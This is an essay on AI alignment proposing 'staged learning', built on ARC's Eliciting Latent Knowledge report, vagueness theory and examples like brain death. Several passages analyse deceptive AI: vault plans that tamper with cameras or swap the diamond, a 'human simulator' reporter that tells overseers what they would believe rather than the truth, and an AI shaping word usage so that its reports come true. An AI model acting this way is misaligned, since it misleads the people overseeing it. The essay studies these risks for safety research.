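# Letting People Learn Before AI Acts: Widening the Range of Questions That Human Concepts Can Settle

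## Questions that human concepts leave unanswered, and the proposal to learn first

Staged learning is a policy for using powerful AI in areas that people do not yet understand. AI acts in a new area only after people have learned enough about it for the questions they care about to have answers there. The policy belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, and it addresses a problem that honesty alone cannot solve. An AI that truthfully reports everything it has worked out may still leave people without an answer to "is this person alive?" or "is that a strawberry?", because it may have created a situation that the ordinary meaning of "alive" or "strawberry" does not cover.

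The policy's closest source is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), usually abbreviated ELK, a long report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. The report sets out the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about the world, rather than what a human observer would believe. Roughly, a model "knows" a fact if something in its computation tracks that fact and the model predicts better because of it.

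### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a toy case in which someone keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can combine to stop even a sophisticated robber. The controls are too complicated for a person, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a *predictor*, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The AI runs the predictor on many sequences. People, or a model that has learned to imitate their judgements, then judge the predicted footage, and the vault carries out the sequence whose footage they like best.

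The people judging the plans see only footage, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera scores as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but the authors don't want to depend on them. This is partly because a strong enough search may find a plan that looks successful on every camera when it isn't, and partly because they see something unstable in adding sensor after sensor to protect a diamond from its own security system.

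But the predictor got the footage right. If it predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond *because* a fake was there, the swap must be represented somewhere in its computation. The setup therefore includes a second component, the *reporter*, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it will keep answering honestly in scenarios they cannot follow.

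Two very different reporters would pass that training. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes them by assuming that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilistic links. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The human's net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". A *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's points, sets the human variable to match and reads off the answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage alone, and gives that conclusion as its answer. The two reporters agree wherever people can see what is going on, so the training data cannot distinguish them. They give different answers once the vault finds a plan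 good enough to fool people, which is the case the reporter was meant to handle.

Translation would be simple if the AI's variables matched human ones. The authors call the case where they don't *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations that a person or an AI uses to describe the world. People might think in terms of rigid bodies while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or the AI might forecast events from sociological principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs. The authors worry most about a messier mismatch, in which the AI's internal workings are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and nobody has the language to describe them.

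### Hidden answers and missing answers

When the vault swaps the diamond for a fake, the answer to "is the diamond still in the room?" is no. The owner cannot see this, but the facts and the meaning of her words settle the question. A question settled in this way is *determinate*, whether or not anyone knows the answer.

Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote a robbery that is much harder to classify, in which someone replaces a diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. Even with a complete record of every atom and every replacement, the owner could still wonder whether her diamond was gone. Their strawberry example raises the same problem. People ask an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch, and it assembles one. It is unclear whether the result is really a strawberry, because strawberries came from strawberry plants and nobody ever had to decide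 which arrangements of atoms count. Christiano and colleagues do not think that a solution to ELK has to answer that question.

Let *s* be the complete state of the world, and let *D*(*q*) be the set of states in which a yes-or-no question *q* has an answer. The answer is hidden when *s* is in *D*(*q*) but some other state in *D*(*q*), with the opposite answer, would produce the same footage. The answer is missing when *s* is outside *D*(*q*). An honest reporter can reveal a hidden answer by supplying facts about *s*, but those facts can't supply a missing one. Philosophers disagree about why words fail to settle some questions and about what it takes to extend them. The *determinate regime* is the range of situations in which all the questions that people care about have answers.

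Human concepts can still settle some questions about very strange situations. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Ajeya Cotra explained that even if a thief used technology no human could follow, the reporter should still get the diamond right, because "the diamond is no longer in the room" is easy to grasp however it came about. Mark Xu wanted correct answers about diamonds no matter how alien the world gets. Another reply from the group described two rooms, one normal with easy questions and one crazy with hard ones, but warned that real cases would mix the two much more thoroughly. The border therefore has to be drawn question by question, since there may be a plain fact about a diamond in a wildly unfamiliar world and no fact to settle a question about a strawberry on a plate in a quiet kitchen.

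Charlie Steiner, a commenter in the same thread, doubted that "the same diamond" is a property of the diamond itself. He argued that human judgement depends on the details of how humans happen to model things, and that an AI that optimises hard may land on exactly the cases where those details matter. ARC's side conceded elsewhere in the thread that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but said it could do without one for now, since the existing training methods fail in cases that nobody would call borderline. That is a good answer for someone looking for flaws in training methods, but less reassuring for someone who wants to keep AI inside the determinate regime and so has to know where it ends.

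Research in 2026 is still mostly about hidden answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training only on feedback about an AI's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. They assume that developers and the AI share the same variables, and leave ontology mismatch to later work. On the practical side, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a language model to reveal what the model knows, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality so that, in use, it can produce what an ideal evaluator would approve.

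A smaller line of work studies the mismatch directly. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee translation between two agents who have learned different internal models of the same environment, though whether "alive" or "strawberry" meets those conditions is a separate question. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for relations among known concepts that no consistent picture built from those concepts alone can accommodate, as a sign that a concept is missing.

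### Asking where the strawberry came from

Christiano and colleagues avoid the strawberry problem by asking how the object got onto the plate instead of what it is. Ordinarily, a strawberry is on a plate because somebody picked it from a strawberry plant. That explanation uses only familiar concepts, and it is either true or false of this object.

An AI could also build a plant from scratch with the right DNA, which would make "strawberry plant" as unclear as "strawberry", so one also has to ask why the plant has its properties. An ordinary plant has them because it grew from a seed, which came from another plant. These answers eventually lead back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual, and there is no doubt about that plant. If the AI assembled the strawberry from atoms, the strawberry didn't grow on a plant at all. An honest reporter would have to say that the atoms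 happened to come together that way, or that something beyond the listener's understanding took place. Either answer shows that the strawberry's history was not ordinary.

"Letting People Learn Before AI Acts" treats a chair the same way. Suppose that between 7:05 and 7:06 somebody replaces a chair one tiny piece at a time with matching pieces. People can argue over whether it is still the same chair, but the explanation "it looks the same because it has just been sitting there" is indisputably false. The chair looks the same because somebody chose the pieces to match.

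The main concern is what happens to people. When a camera shows humans who look safe and happy, the natural explanation is that they are safe and happy and the camera is working. But other histories would produce the same images. The camera may be pointed at a video, at human-shaped automata, or at actors. The original people may still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Each of these scenes looks normal only because someone made it look that way, so each history departs from the natural explanation at some definite point. The reporter only has to avoid claiming the natural explanation when it is false, and doesn't have to describe what happened instead.

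This replaces a question that has no answer with a related one that does. Whether the assembled object is a strawberry remains open, but people who wanted a strawberry with the usual history now have a firm reason to decline it.

### Why narrow questions might be enough

*Narrow elicitation* is ELK restricted to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. It excludes borderline cases and the task of explaining unfamiliar concepts. According to one reply in ARC's discussion, a program as strong at Go as AlphaZero may have no latent knowledge that means anything to a person who has never learned the game, in which case ELK requires nothing of the program.

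Narrow elicitation is a modest goal, but Christiano and colleagues think there is "a good chance" that it suffices for deploying powerful AI safely. They argue that people don't have to work out today what the best possible future looks like. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can take up the hard questions later. To check that they are safe in the meantime, they need mundane facts of the kind that narrow elicitation provides.

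The report's argument rests on the claim that, if the world is going well, whether people are safe never depends on a borderline case. Once it becomes unclear whether humans are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. The AI therefore does not need the correct answer in an unclear case, because people can treat the lack of a clear "yes" as a failure and steer away from it. In the discussion of the report, Xu also argued that the world may grow strange much faster than people can make sense of it, and that narrow questions could secure for them "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate".

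One of the argument's stated assumptions is that it is relatively easy to keep humans safe and fairly happy even while an AI pursues complicated plans on their behalf. If keeping people safe required transforming their bodies or surroundings beyond recognition, there would be no clear case left to steer towards. The plan is to begin with narrow elicitation in any event, since a method that fails on plain questions is unlikely to work on obscure ones.

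### What staying on familiar ground gives up

A rule that rejects every unclear case rejects good cases along with bad ones. The authors list having neurons partly controlled by tiny computers as one way for someone to be lost while still appearing to be fine. Yet a medical implant that took over from neurons destroyed by disease might break the ordinary causal history of the patient's behavior in much the same place. In both cases, an honest reporter asked whether the patient is talking and laughing for the usual reasons would have to say no. People who accept AI's help only where "healthy" and "the same person" plainly apply would have to refuse the implant and anything else outside their present concepts, however good it might be.

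Relying only on current human concepts may be a worthwhile temporary precaution, but as a permanent arrangement it would limit the future to what those concepts happen to cover. Christiano and colleagues do not propose making it permanent. They point out that deciding whether an alien form of life is morally valuable may take concepts that humans currently lack. They propose that AI systems "mostly wait for future humans to figure out what is good", with each person handing the harder judgements on to someone better placed to make them, usually a later version of themselves.

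Staged learning turns that patience into a stricter rule, under which AI acts only within the determinate regime. When people want to enter a domain just beyond it, they first study that domain until the questions they care about have answers there too. The domain then becomes part of the regime, AI may act in it, and people can turn to the next one. This rule refines the 2021 report, which describes a general willingness to wait but does not set a boundary that expands one domain at a time.

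The report contains a good example of a domain that people have not yet learned about. Imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while their AI models it as a virus. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the AI is asked whether there was miasma. The authors' intuition is that it should say yes if the guests caught flu from one another, because the pattern that people call miasma has a real cause, and no if someone poisoned them. But they admit that the concept has too little content to support unambiguous statements, and they would not count a mistake about miasma as a failure by a reporter.

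Suppose that the AI could release an altered virus that passes from person to person and makes them immune to flu. The concept of miasma doesn't settle whether this would add miasma to the air or remove it, because the virus travels as miasma does but leaves people healthier. These people can't ask a better question because they have no notion of a virus. Under staged learning, the AI would hold the virus back while they studied contagion, and they would go on catching flu in the meantime. Afterwards they could ask whether the virus multiplies in human cells, whether it makes anyone ill and whether it can change as it spreads. Those questions have answers, and an honest AI could report what it knows of them so that people could decide whether to release the virus.

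## How a question comes to have an answer

Anyone who follows staged learning needs an exact definition of "no ambiguity", which ARC did without. Philosophers who study vagueness have a definition that provides most of what is needed.

### Precisifications and the determinate regime

Most philosophers count a word as vague if it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) traces such cases to a deficiency of meaning and illustrates this with an invented word. Suppose that a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and that nobody has said anything more about the word. Then "14 is nice" is neither true nor false, and no further arithmetic will help. Now suppose instead that a number is nice if and only if it is greater than 15. The question of whether there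 are infinitely many nice twin primes (primes that differ by two) is then not vague, though perhaps nobody can ever prove the answer.

A *precisification* is a way of making a vague word exact without changing how it applies in the cases its meaning already settles. On some precisifications of the first "nice", 14 counts as nice, and on others it doesn't, but 12 doesn't count on any of them. On Fine's account, known as supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

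A combined question can have a firm answer when neither of its parts does. Fine uses this to object to the simpler-seeming approach of giving borderline sentences a third value, "indefinite", and doing without precisifications. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. But "the blob is pink and red" is plainly false, since no way of sharpening the two words makes one blob both, and "the blob is pink or red" is plainly true.

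The definition follows directly. Let *A* be the set of admissible precisifications of the words in a question *q*. Then *q* is determinate in a state *s*, and *s* belongs to *D*(*q*), if every member of *A* gives the same answer there. With *Q* as the list of questions people care about, the determinate regime *R* is:

*R* = ⋂ *D*(*q*), for all *q* in *Q*

The regime *R* widens when it gains states without losing any. People can widen it by ruling out members of *A*, because fewer precisifications are less likely to disagree. This doesn't unsettle anything already settled, since Fine requires a sentence that is true or false to stay so as its words become more exact. People can also widen *R* by removing questions from *Q*, but this is less reassuring, because *R* would grow even if the question they stopped caring about was whether anyone was alive.

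Fine takes "admissible" as a basic notion instead of defining it. Because the term has borderline cases, the regime's boundary is vague too. Counting doubtful precisifications as admissible is the cautious choice, because it makes the regime smaller and stops the AI sooner.

Epistemicists reject supervaluationism and hold that even "bald" has an exact boundary, at some number of hairs that nobody can know. If they are right, every question of this sort has an answer and the regime has no edge. Staged learning would then have to be about what people could know, and much of what follows would need rewording.

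### Several questions about one state

The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to find the answer. Ramana Kumar, a commenter on the ELK report, couldn't see how the question of whether a diamond is present could be unambiguous if no set of observations could reveal the answer. He allowed that much depends on which observations count, such as whether they include those a person could make after disabling the nanobots that filter what they see. ARC replied that one can imagine toy universes in which the features behind people's beliefs about diamonds are fully understood and plainly present or absent, yet nothing a person could do would reveal which was the case.

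Christiano and colleagues build something close to this from Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by three fixed rules. The inhabitants see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. They have learned to talk about a small object that drifts diagonally. This object is a particular pattern of five cells, so the cells settle whether one is present at a given spot, even where the totals would fit either answer.

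In ARC's discussion thread, Paul Christiano gave reasons for drawing the border question by question instead of sorting whole states into those people understand and those they don't. The natural test of understanding a state is predicting what happens next, and people almost never do that nearly as well as the AI, even in ordinary situations, so by that test they would understand hardly anything. Weird states can also usually be translated into human terms, though the translation loses some details, which look like noise to the person. Christiano concluded that a *property* is ambiguous or not in a given state.

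In an example from the report, tiny machines sit among Bob's neurons. When Alice asks him for a random number, he says seven because a machine nudged an electric field. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as the explanation, since people have no more detailed account of such choices that the machine's interference would contradict. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced Bob's memory computes "Paris". People would normally explain this answer by saying that Bob learned it at school, but here that explanation is false.

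### Four ways of learning an answer

People say that they "learned the answer" in at least four different situations, and staged learning would involve all of them.

The most familiar way is discovery, where the answer was there all along. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, gives the example of atoms. Suppose "atom" means the smallest part of matter that chemical means can separate, with a different kind for each element and the kinds combining in simple whole-number ratios. Scientists needed evidence to establish that anything fits this description. Nobody can say exactly which of a chemist's beliefs about atoms belong to the definition and which are further claims about the world, but Papineau thinks this imprecision is normally harmless, because the possible definitions all refer to the same things.

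Sometimes they don't, and then Papineau would tighten the definition. His example is "belief". Some models of the mind suggest that mental states lack the internal causal structure people commonly ascribe to beliefs. This would mean that there are no beliefs only if that structure is part of what "belief" means, and Papineau thinks that this has never been settled.

Physics has a clearer example of such refinement. Newtonian physicists took mass to be a single quantity that is the same for every observer and gives a body's momentum when multiplied by its velocity. In relativity, no quantity does both. *Rest mass* is the same for every observer, while *relativistic mass* gives the momentum but increases with speed. A body with a rest mass of one kilogram, moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 kilograms. Is its mass still one kilogram?

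In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that the Newtonian word "mass" doesn't settle this. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, the word partially referred to each quantity and determinately to neither. Either quantity is an admissible way to make the old word precise. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true on both readings, so it was true when Newtonians said it, but the question about the fast-moving body had no answer until physicists gave the two quantities separate names. Physicists discovered that there were two quantities, but they could choose which one would keep the name "mass".

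Thomas Kuhn went further and held that "mass" refers to different things in Newton's theory and Einstein's, since Newtonian mass is conserved and Einstein's is convertible with energy. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) argues that whether the reference changes depends on how close together the possible referents are. If a bag of five-gram coins weighs 51 grams, it holds ten coins. The one-gram error doesn't matter because the bag can't hold 10.2 coins. Likewise, a theory with many mistakes can still refer to the same thing if no other candidate is close. Where candidates are close together, a small change in the theory may switch the reference from one to another. Rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal at ordinary speeds, differing by less than one part in a trillion for an airliner, so Newtonians unsurprisingly never had to choose between them.

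People can also learn an answer by deciding it. In *Verifiability* (1945), Friedrich Waismann pointed out that most everyday words have *open texture*, meaning that however clear they seem, a case could turn up that their users never provided for. His example is an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Fine similarly distinguishes words that have borderline cases from words that merely could have them. "Bald" would still be vague in a world where every man had either a full head of hair or none, though nobody there would have reason to notice. The strawberry assembled from atoms is a case of this kind.

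In 2005 astronomers found Eris, a body beyond Neptune about the size of Pluto. Whether it was a planet had no settled answer, because nobody had ever had to say what it takes to be one. The following year the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must, among other things, have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Eris has not. The vote filled a gap for Eris, but it looks more like a reversal for Pluto, which textbooks had listed as a planet for 75 years. Fine says that we can close a gap due to vagueness by extending a word's meaning rather than changing it. A single vote may do both, extending the meaning to cover a new case and changing it for an old one.

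Finally, people may drop the question and ask a better one. Christiano and colleagues' example of miasma is such a case, although their own intuition is that the AI should confirm that miasma was present at the party. An AI that did so would be treating "miasma" as a name for whatever lies behind the pattern. Papineau objects that theories of reference that work like this threaten to make "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists believed burning bodies gave off, refer to deoxygenated gas, and "spirit possession" refer to psychological disturbance. Most people would say that there was no phlogiston and that nobody was possessed. If "miasma" is like "phlogiston", telling the hosts that miasma was present is a kind of white lie.

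Replacing a question, rather than just removing it from *Q*, means finding other questions that serve the same purpose. Doctors never found out how much miasma a sickroom holds. They came to ask instead which organism causes a disease and how it spreads from one person to another. Those questions served the purpose of the old one, which was to work out who would fall ill and how to prevent it.

### "Is this patient dead?"

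Before mechanical ventilators, doctors rarely had to ask what death consists in. Breathing, heartbeat and brain function all stopped within minutes of one another, so a patient who was dead by one definition was soon dead by all of them. A ventilator could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 patients in this condition and called it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

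In the table, each column after the first takes a different permanent loss to be death.

| Patient | Circulation | All brain function | Brainstem function | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart stopped hours ago | dead | dead | dead | dead |
| Under anaesthetic | alive | alive | alive | alive |
| On a ventilator, heart beating, no brain function | alive | dead | dead | dead |
| The same, but the hypothalamus still regulates the body's water | alive | alive | dead | dead |
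| Permanently unconscious, breathing unaided | alive | alive | alive | dead |

The first two patients are easy to classify. The last is fairly easy too, because people ordinarily call someone who breathes unaided alive, so a definition that counted that person as dead would change the word's meaning rather than make it more precise. In 1960, there was no answer to whether the patients in between were dead. As with Fine's blob, there was an answer to the question "Is this patient either dead or never going to wake?", and it was enough for a doctor deciding whether to switch off the ventilator. It was not enough for a transplant surgeon, who needed to know that taking the heart would not kill the patient. The first human heart transplant took place in December 1967.

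In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Doctors were to check that the patient was completely unresponsive, did not move or breathe unaided, and had no reflexes, with a flat brain-wave recording as confirmation. They were to rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, and repeat the tests after 24 hours. The committee said a new criterion was needed because such patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and because the older criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs. These are reasons for wanting an answer rather than evidence about what death is.

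Kansas passed the first American statute in 1970. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most states have adopted in some form, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. British doctors test only the brainstem. The fourth patient in the table is therefore dead in Britain and, on a literal reading of the model law, alive in much of the United States. But American medical societies agreed in 2023 that doctors may declare such patients dead.

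This was a decision, one of the four ways of learning. It rested on the discovery that patients in this state do not recover, but that discovery was about prognosis. It also looks a little like refinement, since "death" had covered several things that used to happen together. But relativity revealed an ambiguity in what physicists had always said about every moving body, whereas the ventilator produced a kind of patient that nobody had ever described.

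Some defenders of the brain criterion claim it is a discovery. They say an organism is dead when it no longer functions as an integrated whole, and that a body without a working brain doesn't function this way. The neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases that suggest otherwise, including bodies that survived for months or years after a diagnosis of brain death, healed wounds and fought off infections. If integration is the test, those patients were alive. This seems to me a reason to defend the criterion, if at all, as a good decision rather than a discovery.

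New Jersey makes an exception to the decision for people whose religion rejects the brain criterion. In December 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath brain dead, and her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until 2018. An attempt to revise the model law began in 2021 but stopped in 2023 because of disagreement. A newer technique also lets surgeons restart circulation in a donor's body after the heart has stopped, while blocking blood flow to the brain. This protects the organs but makes it hard to say that the loss of circulation was irreversible.

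### When learning removes an answer

Before 1905, physicists assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. According to special relativity, whether they do depends on the frame of reference, roughly the state of motion of whoever describes them. If two events are simultaneous in one frame and a distance *x* apart, an observer moving along the line between them at an ordinary speed *v* finds that they happen about *vx*/*c*² apart in time, where *c* is the speed of light. For an observer on an airliner and two events 10,000 kilometres apart, that is about 28 billionths of a second. For events on Earth and in the Andromeda galaxy, walking towards Andromeda instead of standing still changes the time between them by about four days.

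Each reference frame gives an equally good way of making "at the same time" precise. Under supervaluationism, "Did this happen before that?" therefore has a determinate answer only when all frames agree on the order, which they do if a signal no faster than light could have travelled from one event to the other. For other pairs of events, the answer depends on the frame. Physicists can still ask whether two events are simultaneous within a stated frame. Someone timing two events in a laboratory in 1850 was tacitly using the laboratory's frame, so those results stand.

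Einstein showed that people had never had the answer they thought they had. If relativity was true in 1850, the regime was already this small, and only people's estimate of it shrank. This is still a problem for staged learning, because people can only go by their estimate. They could study a domain, conclude in good faith that their questions were determinate there, and be wrong for reasons that only a later theory would reveal.

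Learning can shrink the regime itself by adding questions to *Q*. Once people who believed in miasma learn about viruses, they can ask whether a virus is alive, and biologists still disagree about the answer. If that question is added to *Q*, *R* loses every state that contains a virus, including the present one. Adding "Is he bald?" would have much the same effect. *Q* therefore has to be limited to questions whose answers affect a decision, and whether a virus counts as alive makes no obvious difference to whether anyone should release one.

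### Whether answers are found or made

Suppose a doctor in 1960 said of a patient on a ventilator, "He is already dead." Did the later change in usage make that remark true? The philosopher Henry Jackman defends *temporal externalism*, the view that what people mean by a word depends partly on how their community goes on to use it. In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), he starts from the widely accepted idea that meaning doesn't depend on the speaker alone. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people know the difference. If other people's past and present usage helps fix what a speaker means, Jackman sees little reason to exclude their future usage.

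Later events made it true that the boy born to the Einsteins in 1879 was the future author of relativity from his first day. This does not require backward causation.

A story from Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) shows why temporal externalism still makes people uneasy. Islanders who have never seen an aircraft call the first one a bird if they see it flying, but a house if they find it on the ground with its crew living inside. Either way, they feel that they are using the word as they always have. According to a simple version of temporal externalism, whether "all birds lay eggs" was true on the island the year before could depend on where the aircraft came down.

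Critics such as Jessica Brown, in *Against Temporal Externalism* (2000), have argued that the view does not fit ordinary linguistic practice. In a 2005 reply, Jackman claimed that later changes in usage affect what a word meant earlier only if people make them because they have learned something, and not for convenience. Brain death is a doubtful case by that test because the Harvard committee's reasons were so practical.

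The dispute matters for open cases but not for discoveries, since atoms existed whatever later chemists chose to call them. If Jackman is right, people who study a new domain and settle on a usage may be finding out what their question meant from the start. An AI that could forecast the outcome could then give them the answer now, and they would have less reason to wait. Worse, an AI that could influence the outcome could make its own reports true. It might call a scheme "safe" and then lead people to use the word that way.

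If the critics are right, staged learning creates the answers to open cases. These cases would have no answers yet, and any answer people settle on later would be to a successor of today's question. Nobody could check that decision against a fact that already existed. They could only ask whether the people who made it did so for good reasons and were free to decide otherwise.

A rule for AI doesn't require philosophers to agree. It can restrict the set *A* to what usage and the facts have settled by the time the AI would act, leaving out predictions of later usage. The ventilated patient of 1960 then falls outside the regime even if Jackman is right about what the doctor's remark meant, and an AI gains nothing by predicting or trying to shape what people will say later.

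## Deferring judgement to later, better-informed people

In the ELK report by Christiano and colleagues, an AI acts on predictions of what people will say later, which staged learning gives it no reason to do. The report's appendix on *indirect normativity* describes how people might set the goals of a powerful AI without first working out what is good. Those people specify a procedure for finding out, and the AI aims at whatever the procedure would recommend. The procedure is a *delegation chain*, a sequence of people in which each chooses the next, usually a later version of herself, to make judgements that she can't make yet. The proposal is deliberately rough, and is meant to show why answers to plain questions might be enough to steer an AI through matters that nobody alive understands.

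### One day at a time

Suppose a space probe finds something strange in the ocean under the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. It may be a form of life that people ought to protect, but human concepts don't settle whether it is. A woman whose AI could mine that ocean wants to ask the AI how good the consequences would be. Narrow elicitation can't help her, because her question has no clear answer in the concepts she has.

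But she (*H*₀) can judge her own next 24 hours. In the report's example, she compares the person she will be tomorrow if the AI locks the door with the person she will be if it doesn't. She asks the AI plain questions about each and learns that one has eaten and the other has missed a meal. She then chooses which of them she would rather trust with the next judgement, based on how much she likes what happened to each. She doesn't try to calculate the long-run effects of a locked door.

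She makes the same comparison across all the possible worlds that the AI is considering, and her favourite candidate becomes *H*₁. Then *H*₁ chooses *H*₂, *H*₂ chooses *H*₃, and so on. *H*₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts what she would say. After many rounds there is a final delegate, *H*ₙ, who has had years or generations to study Europa. The AI then takes the action that it predicts *H*ₙ would like best.

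Let *u*(*h*, *c*) be how much a person *h* would like to hand over to a candidate *c*, given honest answers to plain questions about *c*. Let *v*(*h*, *a*) be how much *h* would like the AI to take action *a*. Then:

*H*ₜ₊₁ = the candidate *c* with the highest *u*(*H*ₜ, *c*)

chosen action = the action *a* with the highest *v*(*H*ₙ, *a*)

Each *u* covers a single day and needs only familiar concepts. The hard question appears only in *v*, and by then the person being asked has learned enough to answer it.

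A woman could choose someone other than her later self as the next delegate, perhaps because she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. She could even choose a machine, or she might prefer to think for longer before handing over to anybody. To help her choose, two AIs could debate which candidate deserves her trust, supporting their claims with answers she can understand.

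The formula is a simplification, because in the real world locking the door could lead to many different tomorrows. *H*₀ would be choosing between probability distributions over people. A random member of the distribution she picked would then make the next choice. Members of the same distribution may disagree, so the procedure needs some way of combining their preferences. Christiano and colleagues think such a method exists but don't supply one.

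In a later discussion of the report, Christiano described the chain in years instead of days. Someone looking at a person's life in 2030 may be unable to tell whether it is going well. Asking the person in 2030 would be risky, because whatever went wrong might also have left them content with it. Christiano would instead have each year judged by someone in the year before, who is close enough to understand it. A person in 2028 would judge whether 2029 goes well, and if it does, a person in 2029 would judge 2030.

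Christiano had once proposed a more abstract definition of this kind, code that would output the value of an outcome if run for an extremely long time. He came to doubt that an AI capable of gaining power would necessarily be able to reason about such a definition. It also relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones, whereas the people in the newer chain live in the real world, where their AI defends them. A commenter objected that the chain might still lead to improbable futures, which an AI has little reason to predict well. Christiano answered that the delegates should be as similar as possible to people who will actually exist, because very alien delegates would be hard to predict and might behave strangely.

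### What the proposal assumes

Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions that they consider critical:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People are content for AI to wait, for the most part, until they have worked out what is good. In the meantime it does "the basics" by present moral views, which doesn't stop it from gathering resources or keeping people safe.
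- The AI can reason about what people want and what future people will say, at least at the level of complexity found in the report.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of that complexity too.

The assumption about waiting is partly moral. An AI that handled the basics according to the prevailing views of 1750 might have helped run slave plantations while it waited for people to think further. Present moral views may contain equally serious mistakes, and the chain of delegates would leave them in place until some delegate noticed. Waiting also causes ordinary harms, such as when people go on catching flu while they study contagion.

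The AI has to gather influence because it may have rivals. If people take fifty years to decide what to do about Europa, and a rival AI with its own goals has controlled the moon for forty of them, their decision comes too late. The influence should be flexible enough to serve whatever goals people eventually settle on. Money and secure computers are much more flexible than a half-finished mine.

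If no AI can gain lasting influence over the future, an aligned AI doesn't need to either and can attend to its people's immediate needs. If an unaligned AI can gain such influence, it must already be able to reason about acquiring resources for future copies of itself, which will do the same for later copies. Christiano and colleagues point out that this has the same recursive structure as the delegation chain. An equally capable aligned AI could therefore manage the chain with one additional skill, understanding what its people mean by "safe" and how they want to develop. It would not need to know what distant generations will value, because it can safely assume that they won't want to be powerless.

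The assumptions about safety and waiting are essentially what Christiano earlier called "strategy stealing". *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) states that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, there is a counterpart that a similarly sized group of humans could use to gain a similar amount of flexible influence.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied that humans make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. He argued that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, especially with unaligned AIs around to exploit them. In his view, people may also be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that people can ask the AI to acquire influence they can use later and leave the methods to it, without giving instructions as narrow as "start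 a car company".

That answer requires people to let the AI use methods that they can't follow, which staged learning forbids. A company whose AI may use only well-understood chemistry will probably lose to one whose AI may use anything that works. Humans also can't copy some strategies at all. For example, an AI that doesn't breathe could threaten to ruin the atmosphere, which its human rivals couldn't credibly do. If competition is as fierce as Christiano and colleagues fear, a group that practises staged learning alone may lose all its influence before it reaches the later stages.

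### Waiting, forecasting and staying out

"Let later people decide" could describe three different policies.

Under a policy of *waiting*, the AI leaves Europa's ocean as it is until real people have studied the organisms and reached a verdict. In the meantime, it can still do much else, such as build spacecraft or run a power station on physics that no human understands, provided that people stay safe and keep the option of protecting the ocean.

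Under a policy of *forecasting*, the AI predicts what people would conclude after decades of study. If it predicts that they would approve of mining, it starts mining now, without anyone having to do the studying.

Under staged learning, the AI may not touch the ocean until people have learned enough for their questions about the organisms to have answers. The same condition applies to running the strange power station. If people grew impatient and voted to mine while "would this harm anything?" still had no answer, an AI on the waiting policy could begin, but one under staged learning could not, because it needs more than a verdict.

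The appendix combines waiting with forecasting. Under its formula, the AI acts today on its prediction of what *H*ₙ would like. Christiano and colleagues expect the AI to predict that these distant people will want to be alive, free and in control of resources, but not to predict their views in any detail. An AI that knows only these basic wants will protect them and wait to learn the rest.

The waiting therefore depends on the AI not knowing what *H*ₙ would say about Europa. If an AI could predict that with confidence, the formula would give it the same kind of reason to start mining today as it has to lock the door tonight. It would hold back only if the delegates preferred to reach the verdict in their own time, which the formula doesn't guarantee. If people want AI to wait even when it could guess correctly, they need a separate rule.

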